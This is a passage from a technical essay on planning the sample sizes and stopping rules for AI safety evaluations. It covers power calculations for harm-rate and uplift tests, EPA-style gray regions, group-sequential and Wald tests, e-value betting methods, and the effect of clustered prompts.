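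$$c = p_0 - z_\alpha\frac{\sigma_0}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A model with a true rate of $p_1$ should pass with probability $1-\beta$, so the same pass mark has to lie $z_\beta$ standard errors above $p_1$:

$$c = p_1 + z_\beta\frac{\sigma_1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The smallest test that meets both conditions is the one for which the two expressions are equal. Setting them equal and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sigma_0 + z_\beta\sigma_1}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2$$

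For a 5% chance of false clearance, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645, and for 80% power, $z_\beta$ is 0.842. With a threshold of 5% and an assumed true rate of 2%, the standard deviations are 0.218 and 0.140, so the numerator is about 0.476. Dividing by the distance between the two rates, 0.03, gives 15.9, and squaring that gives about 250 prompts.

Factory inspectors use the same formula. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards institute's handbook of engineering statistics, gives the example of a production line where 10% of items are defective. To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise to 20%, with only a 5% chance of a false alarm, the manager needs to inspect 102 items. Because the formula approximates a count with a smooth curve, NIST also gives a correction that adds one divided by the distance between the two rates (1/0.10 = 10), for a total of 112. The same correction would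 raise the 250 prompts to about 285.

For small tests it is better to calculate the binomial probabilities directly than to use the approximation, because the limit on harmful answers has to be a whole number. As a result, adding prompts can reduce a model's chance of passing. With 234 prompts the limit is 6 harmful answers, and a model with a true rate of 2% passes about 81% of the time. With 250 prompts the limit is still 6, because allowing 7 would push the chance of a false clearance above 5%, so the same model passes only about 76% of the time. At 260 prompts the limit rises to 7 and the chance of passing to 85%. A developer buying a few hundred prompts should check whether the number falls just below or just above a point where the limit rises.

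### Distance from the threshold

The table shows how many prompts the formula requires for a 5% threshold and a 5% chance of false clearance. These numbers are for independent prompts, so a set full of close variants of the same request would have to be larger.

| True harm rate | Prompts for 80% power | Prompts for 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 120 | 170 |
| 2% | 250 | 390 |
| 3% | 630 | 1,020 |
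| 3.5% | 1,170 | 1,940 |
| 4% | 2,740 | 4,640 |
| 4.5% | 11,400 | 19,600 |
| 4.9% | 292,000 | 509,000 |

The distance between the true rate and the threshold affects the number of prompts needed far more than anything else in the formula. Going from 80% to 95% power requires less than twice as many prompts, while halving the distance, from a true rate of 4% to one of 4.5%, takes about four times as many. The 200 prompts in the running example are nearly enough for a model with a true rate of 2%, but far too few for one at 3.5%, which would give 4 or fewer harmful answers only about 17% of the time.

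If a model's true rate is exactly at the 5% threshold, collecting more samples won't settle the question. The interval narrows around 5%, but a 95% interval still contains the true rate in about 95% of tests, however many prompts the testers use. Testing "until the result is clear" therefore depends on the assumption, usually unstated, that the model's true rate is some distance from the threshold.

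Showing that a model is above the threshold takes more prompts than showing that it is below by the same distance, because answers vary more at higher rates. With a 5% threshold, testers would need about 380 prompts for an 80% chance of putting the lower bound above 5% if the model's true rate is 8%, compared with 250 for the same chance of putting the upper bound below 5% if the true rate is 2%.

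Few AI safety papers publish a sample-size calculation, but *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) does. It tests how often AI models that judge whether an agent has behaved safely change their verdicts when the safety policy is reworded without changing its meaning. Some judges change about 5% of their verdicts even when the prompt stays the same, so the study tests whether rewording raises that rate. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% with 80% power takes 185 cases, and detecting a rise to 8% takes 477. Weng and colleagues had 200 to 500 cases per judge and report that only one judge had enough to detect the smaller rise, which helps readers tell which null results are informative.

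### Why the observed rate is a poor guide

The developer with 7 harmful answers in 200 could use the measured rate of 3.5% as $p_1$, for which the table gives 1,170 prompts. This is optimistic, because a test of that size reaches 80% power only if the true rate is 3.5% or lower. If the true rate is 4%, which the first test doesn't rule out, the model's chance of passing is about 47%, and at 4.5% it is about 18%. An equal error in the other direction doesn't offset this, since a model with a true rate of 3% would pass about 97% of the time, only 17 points more than planned.

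We can get a single figure by averaging over the possible true rates, using the prior from the first section, which treats every rate as equally likely before the test. The model then has about a 53% chance of passing a fresh test of 1,170 prompts. No sample size could raise this average to 80%, because after 7 harmful answers in 200, the same prior gives a probability of about 21% that the model is at or over the limit, in which case a larger test should fail it.

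Selection makes the problem worse, because developers are more likely to pay for a second test when the first one looked promising, and promising results are partly luck. A model whose true rate is exactly at the 5% limit will give 9 or fewer harmful answers in 45% of 200-prompt tests, and so appear to be below the limit. Its measured rate in those tests averages about 3.7%. A developer who used that figure to plan the second test would budget for about 1,500 prompts, and the model would have a 5% chance of passing.

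Data from comparable earlier models would be a better basis for $p_1$, where they exist. Otherwise, instead of guessing the true rate, the planner can set $p_1$ to the highest rate below the limit at which failing a model would be a serious mistake.

### The gray region

Environmental regulators answer this question as a standard step in planning. In its guidance on collecting data for decisions about contaminated soil, water and waste, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2006) has planners define a "gray region" next to the legal limit before they take any samples. If the true value falls in this region, it is "too close to call", and the planners accept a high chance of error because they consider the consequences minor. The region runs from the limit to the point where a wrong conclusion would start to matter. Its width is the "minimum detectable difference", which is $p_0 - p_1$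 in the formula.

In one of the guide's examples, the contamination limit is 100 parts per million, and the planners assume that the site is at or above it until the data show otherwise. They set no limit on the chance of error for true values between 80 and 100, which is the gray region. They accept a 10% chance of wrongly clearing the site if the true value is 100, and a 10% chance of wrongly failing to clear it if the value is 80. They accept less error farther from the gray region, 1% at 140 and 5% at 60.

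An AI developer could do the same by announcing a gray region from 3.5% to 5% and testing on 1,170 prompts. Models below 3.5% would have at least an 80% chance of passing, and models at or above 5% would have at most a 5% chance. A model in between might well fail, and everyone would know beforehand that the test was not designed to reliably pass such models. The developer should also announce what happens to a model whose result is unresolved, or the argument will start again after the test.

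The starting assumption determines which side of the limit the gray region is on. If planners assume a site is clean until the data show otherwise, the region lies above the limit, from 100 to 120 in EPA's other example, and the sites the test may misjudge are contaminated. For AI models, this corresponds to the lower-bound rule, and the models in the gray region are over the limit. EPA tells planners to choose the starting assumption by asking which error has worse consequences near the limit. For an intolerable risk, that error is presumably a false clearance.

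Mistakes inside the region may not be minor, since a developer whose model has a true rate of 4.5% loses a good deal if it can't be released. But for harm rates, the developer can often lower the rate instead of testing more. If a better filter brings the rate down from 4.5% to 2%, the number of prompts needed falls from about 11,400 to about 250, and the model is safer as well. It is harder to make a model slightly worse at hacking, so for a capability threshold a narrow region may be worth the extra samples.

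EPA recommends starting with a 1% limit for both error rates and writing down the reasons for anything looser. For a gray region from 3.5% to 5%, this takes about 3,880 prompts, instead of the 1,170 needed with the 5% false clearance and 80% power (a 20% error rate) in the table above. The guide gives "5% and 20%" as its example of limits that planners should not adopt arbitrarily, although it also reports that the agency's soil-screening guidance suggests those figures as starting values. EPA expects planners to begin with strict limits, check the cost of sampling, and relax the limits only as far as the consequences allow, repeating these steps as needed.

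The guide also identifies a gap in rules that require only that an upper confidence bound be below the limit. If a regulator adopts such a rule for harm rates without specifying a gray region or a minimum power, the rule limits the rate of false clearances, but the rate of false alarms depends on the sample size the developer chooses.

Testing several categories of harm raises the requirement again. Suppose a model has a true rate of 2% in each of ten categories and must pass every test. If the results are independent, an 80% chance of passing all ten requires a chance of nearly 98% on each, which takes about 460 prompts per category instead of 250. The limit on false clearance needs no adjustment, because a model that is dangerous in one category must still pass that category's test to be cleared.

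### Uplift trials

For an uplift trial, let $p_C$ be the success rate of people without the model, $p_M$ the success rate of people with it, and $\delta$ the threshold that the upper bound of the measured uplift has to stay below. The reasoning is the same as for one model, except that both groups contribute sampling error and a given uplift can come from many different pairs of success rates, so the usual approximation uses the assumed true rates for both terms. The number of people in each group is

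$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,\bigl[p_C(1-p_C) + p_M(1-p_M)\bigr]}{\bigl(\delta - (p_M - p_C)\bigr)^2}$$

Take the Berkeley threshold of 25 points and suppose that 25% of people succeed without the model. If the true uplift is 10 points, the two variance terms are 0.1875 and 0.2275, the distance to the threshold is 0.15, and the trial needs about 115 people per group. At other values of the true uplift, again with a 5% chance of false clearance:

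| True uplift | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 38 | 65 |
| 5 points | 62 | 108 |
| 10 points | 115 | 200 |
| 15 points | 265 | 463 |
| 20 points | 1,080 | 1,880 |

These sample sizes are smaller than those for harm rates only because the distances from the threshold are larger. Outcomes vary much more among people who succeed a quarter or half of the time than among responses from a model that nearly always refuses. Researchers also have to recruit and screen each participant, then supervise them for hours or weeks. The trial from the first section, with 40 people per group, could be expected to clear only a model that gave little or no help.

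The required sample size also depends on the baseline success rate, which testers may not know until the trial is over. For a true uplift of 10 percentage points, a trial needs about 50 people per group if 5% succeed without the model, and about 135 if half do. A small pilot with only a control group would help testers estimate the baseline beforehand, and needs no access to the model.

Actual trials are mostly too small to settle the question. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 specialists about 16 studies of how AI access changes people's performance. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000. A trial of median size, split into two equal groups, would have an 80% chance of clearing the 25-point threshold only if the true uplift were about 4 points or less.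 Fewer than half of these studies were about misuse, so many never had to clear such a threshold. But Vaccaro and colleagues collected misuse studies by AI companies and others, and those that report group sizes had between 4 and 25 people or teams per group. With 25 per group and a baseline of 25%, even a model that gave no uplift would clear the threshold only about 65% of the time.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a framework for better trials. A trial should compare people using the model with people who have only search engines and other ordinary tools. It should also test the model by itself, to find out whether the people contribute anything or merely pass on its answers. The framework calls for at least 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, at a significance level of 5%. This minimum comes from Registered Reports, a type of journal article in which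 reviewers approve the study plan before the researchers collect data.

In this framework, power serves the same purpose as the limit on false clearance in the formula above, since 95% power limits the chance of missing a dangerous uplift to 5%. At that power, detecting a rise from 25% to 50%, exactly at the Berkeley threshold, takes about 91 people per group. The framework's own example of a smallest effect, a fivefold gain, takes about 220 people per group for a rise from 2% to 10% but roughly 30 for a rise from 10% to 50%. With a baseline above 20%, no model could raise success fivefold, so a planner would need another definition of the smallest effect that matters.

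Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces a trial's power. Suppose the trial with 91 people per group measures ten outcomes and applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by ten. The power to detect a 25-point uplift on any one outcome then falls from 95% to about 79%. Vaccaro and colleagues ask researchers to report corrected and uncorrected p-values side by side, with full effect sizes and confidence intervals. Analysts who insist on the strict correction could restore 95% power by recruiting about 140 people per group.

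Nobody can run a trial of this size for every new version of an AI model, so they also propose a statistical model that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. Human trials would then be for spot checks and for AI models whose predicted uplift exceeds a set level. The proposal is sensible, but the statistical model has to be fitted to earlier trials, most of which were too small to measure uplift well.

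### Clearing a threshold and comparing two models

Developers often report that a new model is safer than the last one. This usually takes more data to establish than showing that the new model's harm rate is below a threshold, because the threshold is a fixed number, while the earlier model's harm rate is an estimate with its own error.

The 22.6% chance that AdvBench would detect a halving from 1% comes from Kaur's audit of eight evaluation suites, which concerns this kind of comparison. For the other suites, the chance ranges from 14.9% for XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59.3% for the 2,100-question version of SafetyBench. HarmBench, with 400 prompts, reaches 18.7%. To detect that halving with 80% power, the developer would need 3,679 prompts per model with a one-sided test, or 4,670 with a two-sided one. Four of the eight suites are large enough to detect a halving from 8% with the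 same power.

Kaur assumes the same harm rates for every suite, so these figures differ only because the suites have different numbers of prompts. They don't rank the suites by quality. Some of the suites don't measure harmful answers. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The audit is still a fair check on developers who cite any of these suites as evidence that a new model is safer.

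Certifying a single model takes fewer prompts than comparing two. Kaur calculates that 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of false certification below 5% for a harm rate of 1%, provided that none of them draws a harmful answer. Seven of the eight suites are at least that large. But this calculation limits only false certification, and a model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would pass the test only about 22% of the time. To give that model an 80% chance of passing, the one-sample formula requires about 1,990 prompts, with some harmful answers allowed. Comparing two models requires 3,679 prompts for each, nearly four times as many in total.

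Developers can compare two models with fewer samples by giving both the same prompts and analysing the results in pairs. Only prompts on which one model refuses and the other gives a harmful answer then help show which is safer. The more the models' failures overlap, the fewer prompts are needed. If the safer model fails only on prompts where the other one also fails, about 1,340 shared prompts would be enough to detect a halving of the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. If the failures are unrelated, pairing barely reduces the number of samples needed.

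*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) planned a paired test of whether a safety layer makes chatbots better at escalating risky conversations. The test needed 197 conversations per model for 80% power with a two-sided test. The researchers were looking for what they describe as a small to moderate effect, and they set the smallest meaningful effect at 0.20 on Cohen's *h*. This scale measures the difference between two proportions so that equal differences in *h* are about equally hard to detect wherever the proportions fall. A rise from 50% to 60% is about 0.20, as is a fall from 5% to 1.6%. A fall from 1% to 0.5% is only about 0.06, and detecting it would require nearly 12 times as many conversations by the same calculation.

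## Adding samples after seeing the result

The sample sizes above assume that a developer picks a number of prompts, runs them all and analyses the results once. Raman and colleagues advise enlarging the sample when the interval contains the threshold, which doesn't fit this assumption because the decision to continue depends on the data. A developer who extends only the tests that a model fails gives the model a second chance to pass by luck.

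A model whose true harm rate is exactly at the 5% limit has a 2.6% chance of passing the upper-bound rule in a 200-prompt test, which requires 4 or fewer harmful answers. In a single test of 400 prompts, which requires 12 or fewer, its chance is 3.6%. If the developer starts with 200 prompts and, whenever the model fails, adds 200 more and applies the rule to all 400, the model passes 5.2% of the time. That is twice the rate for the first test alone and just over the 5% that the rule allows. Under the mean rule, one extension raises this model's chance of passing from 45% to about 59%.

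If the developer checks after every prompt and stops as soon as the upper bound drops below 5%, the model will eventually pass, given an unlimited budget. The interval in the final report would look like one from a test with a fixed sample size, but it would not have 95% coverage.

### How fast the error grows

*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) tabulates the size of this effect. The table shows how often a trial of two equally good treatments will find a "significant" difference if researchers run an ordinary two-sided 5% test at each of several equally spaced looks at the data. The last column gives the stricter level that each test must use to keep the overall false positive rate at 5%.

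| Looks at the data | Overall error with 5% tests | Level needed at each look |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

With 1,000 looks the error rate reaches 53%, and it approaches 100% as the number of looks grows without limit. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* traces these figures to a 1969 paper by Peter Armitage and colleagues.

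Under the upper-bound rule, adding samples after seeing the result increases the rate of false clearance. Repeated one-sided 5% tests inflate it about as much, to roughly 8% with two looks and 13% with five. The rate in the 200-prompt example was lower only because harmful answers come in whole numbers, which put the error rate at each cut-off below 5%.

It is still reasonable to want to extend a test. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* observes that researchers often regard adding participants as a legitimate way to increase power, and *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability* confirms that it does increase power. The extra data are sound, but it is a mistake to judge them by a criterion designed for a single analysis.

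### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

Some procedures stop when the estimate is precise enough, whichever side of the threshold it is on. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) proposes one for software engineering. The tester runs a minimum number of trials, then adds one at a time until the confidence interval is no wider than a target or the budget runs out. In a case study on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the target was an interval one percentage point wide. A Gemini model reached it after the minimum of 30 complete runs, while a Qwen model whose results varied more needed 67.

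Stopping when the interval reaches a target width is much safer than stopping when the result is favourable, but for a harm rate the width still depends partly on the result. Intervals for a proportion are narrower near zero, so a lucky run of harmless answers ends the test early. With the Wilson method and a target width of 4 percentage points, a test with no harmful answers stops after 93 prompts, whereas one with a steady 5% harmful answers runs to about 470. Ortin wants researchers to report and assess the stopping rule and the interval's coverage together.

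*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, software from the UK AI Security Institute that includes a safeguard against stopping too early when successes are rare. When measured performance is below 1%, the program multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so it keeps sampling. Coverage can still be poor. In one simulation, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time, which Pilditch attributes to small samples rather than a fault in the statistical model.

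Optstop uses Bayesian intervals, and Pilditch cites the principle that Bayesian conclusions don't depend on why data collection stopped. This principle is correct. With a flat prior, 7 harmful answers in 200 give a 21% probability that the model is at or over the limit, whatever the testers had planned. If the prior is right, a developer who clears models when this probability falls below 5% will be wrong about at most 5% of the models cleared. But each time the developer checks the results, a particular model at the limit gets another chance to pass, so a regulator who wants a guarantee that doesn't depend on the prior must still account for the repeated looks.

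A precise result may also fail to show whether the true rate is above or below the limit. For example, an interval 5 points wide around a rate of 3.5% contains a 5% limit, but a stopping rule based on width would end sampling at that point.

### Planning the second stage

The simplest remedy is to plan the extension beforehand and adjust the pass mark. For example, a developer could announce that a model passes if it gives 3 or fewer harmful answers to 200 prompts. A model that gives more would get another 200 prompts and pass if it gives 12 or fewer harmful answers across all 400. Under this rule, a model exactly at the limit passes 4.0% of the time. A model with a true harmful-answer rate of 2% passes about 94% of the time, the same as in a fixed test of 400 prompts, but needs only about 314 prompts on average.

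Under this plan, a model with 7 harmful answers in the first 200 is cleared only if it gives 5 or fewer in the next 200. This would happen 79% of the time if its true rate of harmful answers were 2%, and 6% of the time if it were 5%. A developer who has already applied the ordinary cut-off of 4 can still correct the procedure by lowering the second cut-off from 12 to 11, which keeps the overall false clearance rate at 3.8% if there is no third stage.

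For more than two looks at the data, statisticians use group-sequential designs. Pocock's design applies the same corrected significance level at every look, while O'Brien and Fleming's, also common, requires very strong evidence early and relaxes towards the end. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) gives the boundaries for five looks. Pocock's is 2.41 standard errors throughout, and O'Brien and Fleming's falls from 4.56 to 2.04. In a 1,000-prompt test against a 5% limit, the O'Brien-Fleming design could not show that any model was below the limit at the first look, after 200 prompts, because the observed rate would have to be about 7 percentage points below 5%. The strict early boundaries keep the final one close to the usual 1.96, so the design loses almost no power.

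Both designs require a fixed number of looks. DeMets and Lan remove this restriction by treating the permitted error as a budget and specifying how quickly the testers may spend it. If $t$ is the fraction of the planned sample collected so far, two possible spending functions are

$$\alpha_{\text{OBF}}(t) = 2 - 2\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}}{\sqrt{t}}\right), \qquad \alpha_{\text{Pocock}}(t) = \alpha\ln\bigl(1 + (e-1)t\bigr)$$

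where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution and $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a 5% budget. Halfway through, the O'Brien-Fleming version has spent about 0.6 of the 5 percentage points and the Pocock version 3.1. At each look, the analyst sets the boundary so that the total error so far matches the function. The testers fix the function and the planned total in advance, but not the number or timing of the looks. Someone who chose the looks by watching the trend could at worst double the error, according to work that DeMets and Lan cite, though with the common functions even calculated attempts had little effect.

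These corrections apply only to decisions to clear a model. Testers can stop and fail a model at any time without raising the rate of false clearance, because a failed model is not cleared. However, some safe models will fail because of a chance run of bad results.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald developed a test that checks after every observation. His work was for wartime quality control, and the US government kept it secret until the war ended. His sequential probability ratio test compares two specific rates using the likelihood ratio from the discussion of release decisions. For a 5% threshold and an assumed safe rate of 2%, after $x$ harmful answers in $n$ prompts, the ratio is

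$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{0.05}{0.02}\right)^{x}\left(\frac{0.95}{0.98}\right)^{n-x}$$

Each harmful answer multiplies it by 2.5, and each harmless one by about 0.97. To keep both errors at about 5%, the testers continue while $\Lambda$ is between 1/19 and 19, where 19 is 0.95 divided by 0.05. Taking logarithms turns the limits into two parallel lines:

$$\text{clear if } x \le 0.0328\,n - 3.11, \qquad \text{fail if } x \ge 0.0328\,n + 3.11$$

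A model that gives no harmful answers passes after 95 prompts, and for each harmful answer it needs about 30 more harmless ones to pass. At 200 prompts, a model with 3 or fewer harmful answers passes, one with 10 or more fails, and one with 4 to 9 needs more testing.

The average number of prompts needed is the average final value of $\log\Lambda$ divided by its average change per prompt. This gives about 220 prompts if the true rate is 2% and about 165 if it is 5%, compared with about 385 for a test with a fixed number of prompts and the same error rates. No other test with error rates as low needs fewer prompts on average when the true rate is 2% or 5%.

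The disadvantage is that the test has no maximum length. It ends eventually with probability 1, although *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* claims that it is bound to continue forever when the truth lies between the two hypotheses. The test is slowest at a true rate of about 3.3%, where it averages about 305 prompts. Individual tests can run much longer, so a developer needs a cap. If a model that reaches the cap counts as not cleared, the cap can't increase false clearance.

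*AgentAssay* (2026) applies Wald's test to AI agents that should complete at least 90% of their tasks. It reports that detecting a fall to 80% takes 109 trials with a fixed sample, while Wald's test takes an average of 52 if the agent still completes 90% and 34 if it has fallen to 80%. The second average looks too low. Wald's formula with the paper's error rates of 5% and 10% gives about 54 trials in both cases, so the test reduces the number of trials by about half, not by the 69% the paper claims.

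### Bets, e-values and confidence sequences

Wald's test requires the developer to settle on two rates and two boundaries. A newer family of methods lets testers look whenever they like and stop for any reason. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, explain it through betting. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, prompt by prompt, against the assumption that the model is over the limit. If the assumption is true, no bet is favourable, so the wealth is unlikely ever to become large. A result known as Ville's inequality makes this exact:

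$$P(\text{wealth ever reaches } 1/\alpha) \le \alpha$$

At the 5% level, the tester may therefore clear the model as soon as the wealth reaches 20, no matter how often anyone has checked the results. The wealth is an e-value, a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the assumption is true. E-values from successive batches can be multiplied, as *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) explains, whereas p-values need special corrections.

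The inverse of Wald's ratio is one such bet. Each harmless answer multiplies the wealth by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, and each harmful one multiplies it by 0.4. For a model with a harm rate of exactly 5%, the expected multiplier is 0.95 × 1.0316 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 1, so the bet is fair. For higher harm rates, it loses on average. After 7 harmful answers in 200, the wealth is about 0.66. After 4, it is about 11, which is not yet enough to pass, although the same result would pass a fixed 200-prompt test. This test is stricter at 200 prompts because it allows sampling to continue. A model with a true harm rate of 2% passes after about 250 prompts on average.

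The bet has to suit the model's true rate. If that rate is above about 3.3%, the wealth from this bet tends to shrink over a long test, because the occasional large losses outweigh the many small gains. A model with a true rate of 4% would probably never clear, however long the test ran. Practical methods therefore adjust the bets as data arrive or spread the wealth over several bets. The tester must choose each bet before seeing the answer it applies to, so nobody can look back at old results and pick the bet that would have won.

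A tester can run a separate bet against every possible harm rate and keep the rates not yet rejected. This gives a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true rate at once with a stated probability, so the interval is still valid when the tester stops. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one as a safety test would, sampling until the whole interval is on one side of a limit. But its general-purpose formula doesn't use the low variability of rare events, so it needs more samples than necessary when harm is rare. At 200 prompts the interval extends 12 percentage points either side of the estimate, and a model with a measured rate of 2% would need about 3,500 prompts before the whole interval was below a 5% limit.

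Clinical researchers face a similar choice. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) recommends presenting e-values to regulators as a planned sequential analysis with one threshold and no fixed schedule for looking at the data, but acknowledges that regulators are not very familiar with e-values.

### What sequential tests have saved

Published methods greatly reduce the number of samples needed to evaluate language models, though the size of the reduction depends on what they are compared with. Across nine settings, Pilditch's optstop used 57–97% fewer trials than a plan of about 2,000 per setting, and scores changed by 0.6 percentage points on average. *CELEUS* (2026) builds confidence sequences from e-values and reaches its target precision with 54–62% fewer evaluated samples than other methods. It focuses on the questions whose answers would be most informative and uses a cheaper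 model's predictions for the rest.

Zhou and colleagues use a betting-based test to decide whether an update has made a model better, worse or neither, and an AI judge to choose which answers humans should check. Checking mostly the answers the judge is unsure about can increase the number of human labels needed, because a rare mistake by a confident judge would lose the bettor so much that every bet has to stay small. In their experiments, this approach needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Their method checks each answer with a probability at least proportional to how far the judge's prediction could be too high, and it needed fewer labels than the alternatives.

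Average sample sizes can make a method look better than it is if they omit tests that never finished. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) certifies that an update has not made a model worse by more than a set tolerance. In one group of comparisons, the median was 600 labels for a tolerance of 2 percentage points, 1,015 for 1 point and 1,012 for half a point. But most of the half-point audits hit their cap without reaching a verdict, and the paper makes clear that the median excludes them.

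Most of these savings come from tests of accuracy or writing, but some papers apply similar methods to harm. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses a betting-based test to check whether a model's toxicity has changed from a baseline, and *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares a simple alarm with an e-value test for spotting malicious conversations. The arithmetic is the same for a harm rate, so developers have no technical reason to delay using these methods to measure one.

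### Many categories and repeated attempts

Safety evaluations usually cover many categories of harm. Requiring a model to clear every category does not make false clearance more likely, but it holds back more safe models. A model that is safe in all 20 categories passes every test only about 12% of the time if the tests are independent and each has 90% power. If the model's true rate is 2% in each category, raising its chance of passing all 20 tests to 80% takes about 510 prompts per category instead of 320, or 10,200 in total.

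The betting test works better here. With the bet described above, the same model would eventually clear all 20 categories, using about 5,000 prompts on average, because testing stops early in the easy categories and continues in the unlucky ones. The chance of false clearance in any category is still at most 5%. But a category whose true rate is 4% could use up the rest of the budget, so each category needs a cap on prompts.

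If a developer can unlock each category separately, the chance of at least one false clearance grows with the number of categories. A model exactly at the limit in all 20 categories would have a 64% chance of clearing at least one if each is tested at the 5% level. For trials with several outcomes, Pocock suggests naming one as primary and treating the others as informal checks, but that makes little sense when the harm could come from any one category.

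Retesting a model after small changes creates the same problem. If its harm rate stays exactly at the limit, the model has about a 14% chance of passing at least one of three fresh tests at the 5% level. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) suggests dividing the permitted error among release attempts in advance. A developer could allow 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second and half the previous amount for each later attempt, so that the total never exceeds 5%.

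### Writing the stopping rule down

None of these corrections works if the developer can choose among them after seeing the results. In Pocock's survey of cancer trials, 33 of 40 investigators had analysed results while the trial was running, but of the 38 who said whether they had a stopping rule, 22 did not. Klim McPherson had argued in 1974 that the protocol should specify how many times the results would be analysed and when, as the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts.

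The written plan for a safety evaluation should specify the threshold, the pass rule, the definition of a harmful answer, the source of any extra prompts, the maximum sample size, and the outcome if the result is still unresolved at that size. The last two matter most when the result is unwelcome. A developer who extends an evaluation after a fail but accepts a pass can describe each extension as an attempt to improve precision, and an outsider who sees only the final interval cannot tell whether the decision to extend depended on the result.

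Some AI researchers already work this way. *Pay Only for Disagreement* fixed four success criteria before its main experiments and recorded two amendments before collecting the relevant data. It also reserved random seeds (the numbers that determine a simulation's random choices) and used them only once, for the final replication.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) preregistered a rule for about 700,000 samples. If no new type of behaviour appeared 10 or more times, the conclusion would be that none occurred at a rate above about 1 in 35,000. A behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times on average, and fewer than 10 times in only about 0.5% of such studies. The rule allows for up to ten new types, which brings the total error to 5%. It also makes the strong assumption that the search would find every type that appeared at least 10 times, though readers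 can see this assumption and dispute it.

As a further protection, medical trials limit who sees the interim results. Pocock recommends some secrecy because investigators who see a promising but inconclusive difference may behave differently afterwards. DeMets and Lan describe independent monitoring committees that review the data and recommend whether to stop. In an automated evaluation, the developer's staff can usually watch the harm rate change as the answers come in. An outside evaluator could run the test and reveal only whether the model has passed, failed or needs to be tested on more prompts.

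## Errors that a larger sample does not reduce

A confidence interval accounts only for random variation in which prompts the testers drew. It assumes that the prompts are independent, that the grader marks every answer correctly, and that the model behaves in the test as it would in use. If an assumption fails, the interval is too narrow or estimates the wrong rate. Adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't fix this, and it can make testers more likely to wrongly conclude that the model's risk is below the threshold.

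### Prompts that resemble one another

Test writers often produce prompts from templates, changing the chemical or the target and keeping the rest. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so testers learn less from ten versions than from ten unrelated prompts. The intra-cluster correlation, $\rho$, measures this similarity as the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between templates. It is 0 if results from the same template are no more alike than results from different templates, and 1 if prompts from the same template always give the same result.

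If each outcome has variance $\sigma^2$, the total for a group of $m$ prompts has variance $m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$, where the second term comes from the pairs within the group. Dividing by $m\sigma^2$, the variance for independent prompts, gives the design effect, and dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\text{DEFF}}$$

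For 200 prompts in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the design effect is 1.9, so the prompts give about as much information as 105 independent ones. With 7 harmful answers, the Wilson interval widens from 1.7%–7.0% to about 1.3%–9.0%. The correlation also makes false clearance more likely: under the upper-bound rule, which requires 4 or fewer harmful answers, the chance that a model exactly at the 5% limit passes rises from 2.6% to about 8%.

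The 8% comes from a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own harm rate and those rates follow a beta distribution. Kaur recommends such models when clustering is substantial, because an effective sample size is only an approximation and is usually not a whole number, so it isn't a valid sample size for the Clopper-Pearson formula.

Safety testers rarely publish the correlation, but other tests of language models indicate its rough size. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured it for maths problems made from shared templates and for programming tasks from the same software repository. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) reports it for industrial maintenance questions, many of which were generated from the same rule. *Who Gets Named* (2026) reports it for repeated answers to one prompt.

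| What the trials share | Source | Correlation | Group size | Design effect | 200 trials count as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repository | Qiu | 0.037 | 20 | 1.7 | 117 |
| Prompt | *Who Gets Named* | 0.258 | 20 | 5.9 | 34 |
| Maths template | Qiu | 0.74 | 10 | 7.7 | 26 |
| Maintenance rule | *DiagnosticIQ* | 0.90 | 45 | 40 | 5 |

In Qiu's main experiment, a small model answered 100 maths problems. When each problem came from a different template, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 99% of the time. When the problems came from 10 templates with ten variants each, the intervals were about as wide but contained the true score only 51% of the time. Qiu then used a pilot on 15 other questions to estimate the correlation between variants of the same template, and widened the intervals by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage to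 at least 93%. Resampling whole templates from the test itself gave only 85% coverage, because ten templates are too few to estimate well how much templates differ.

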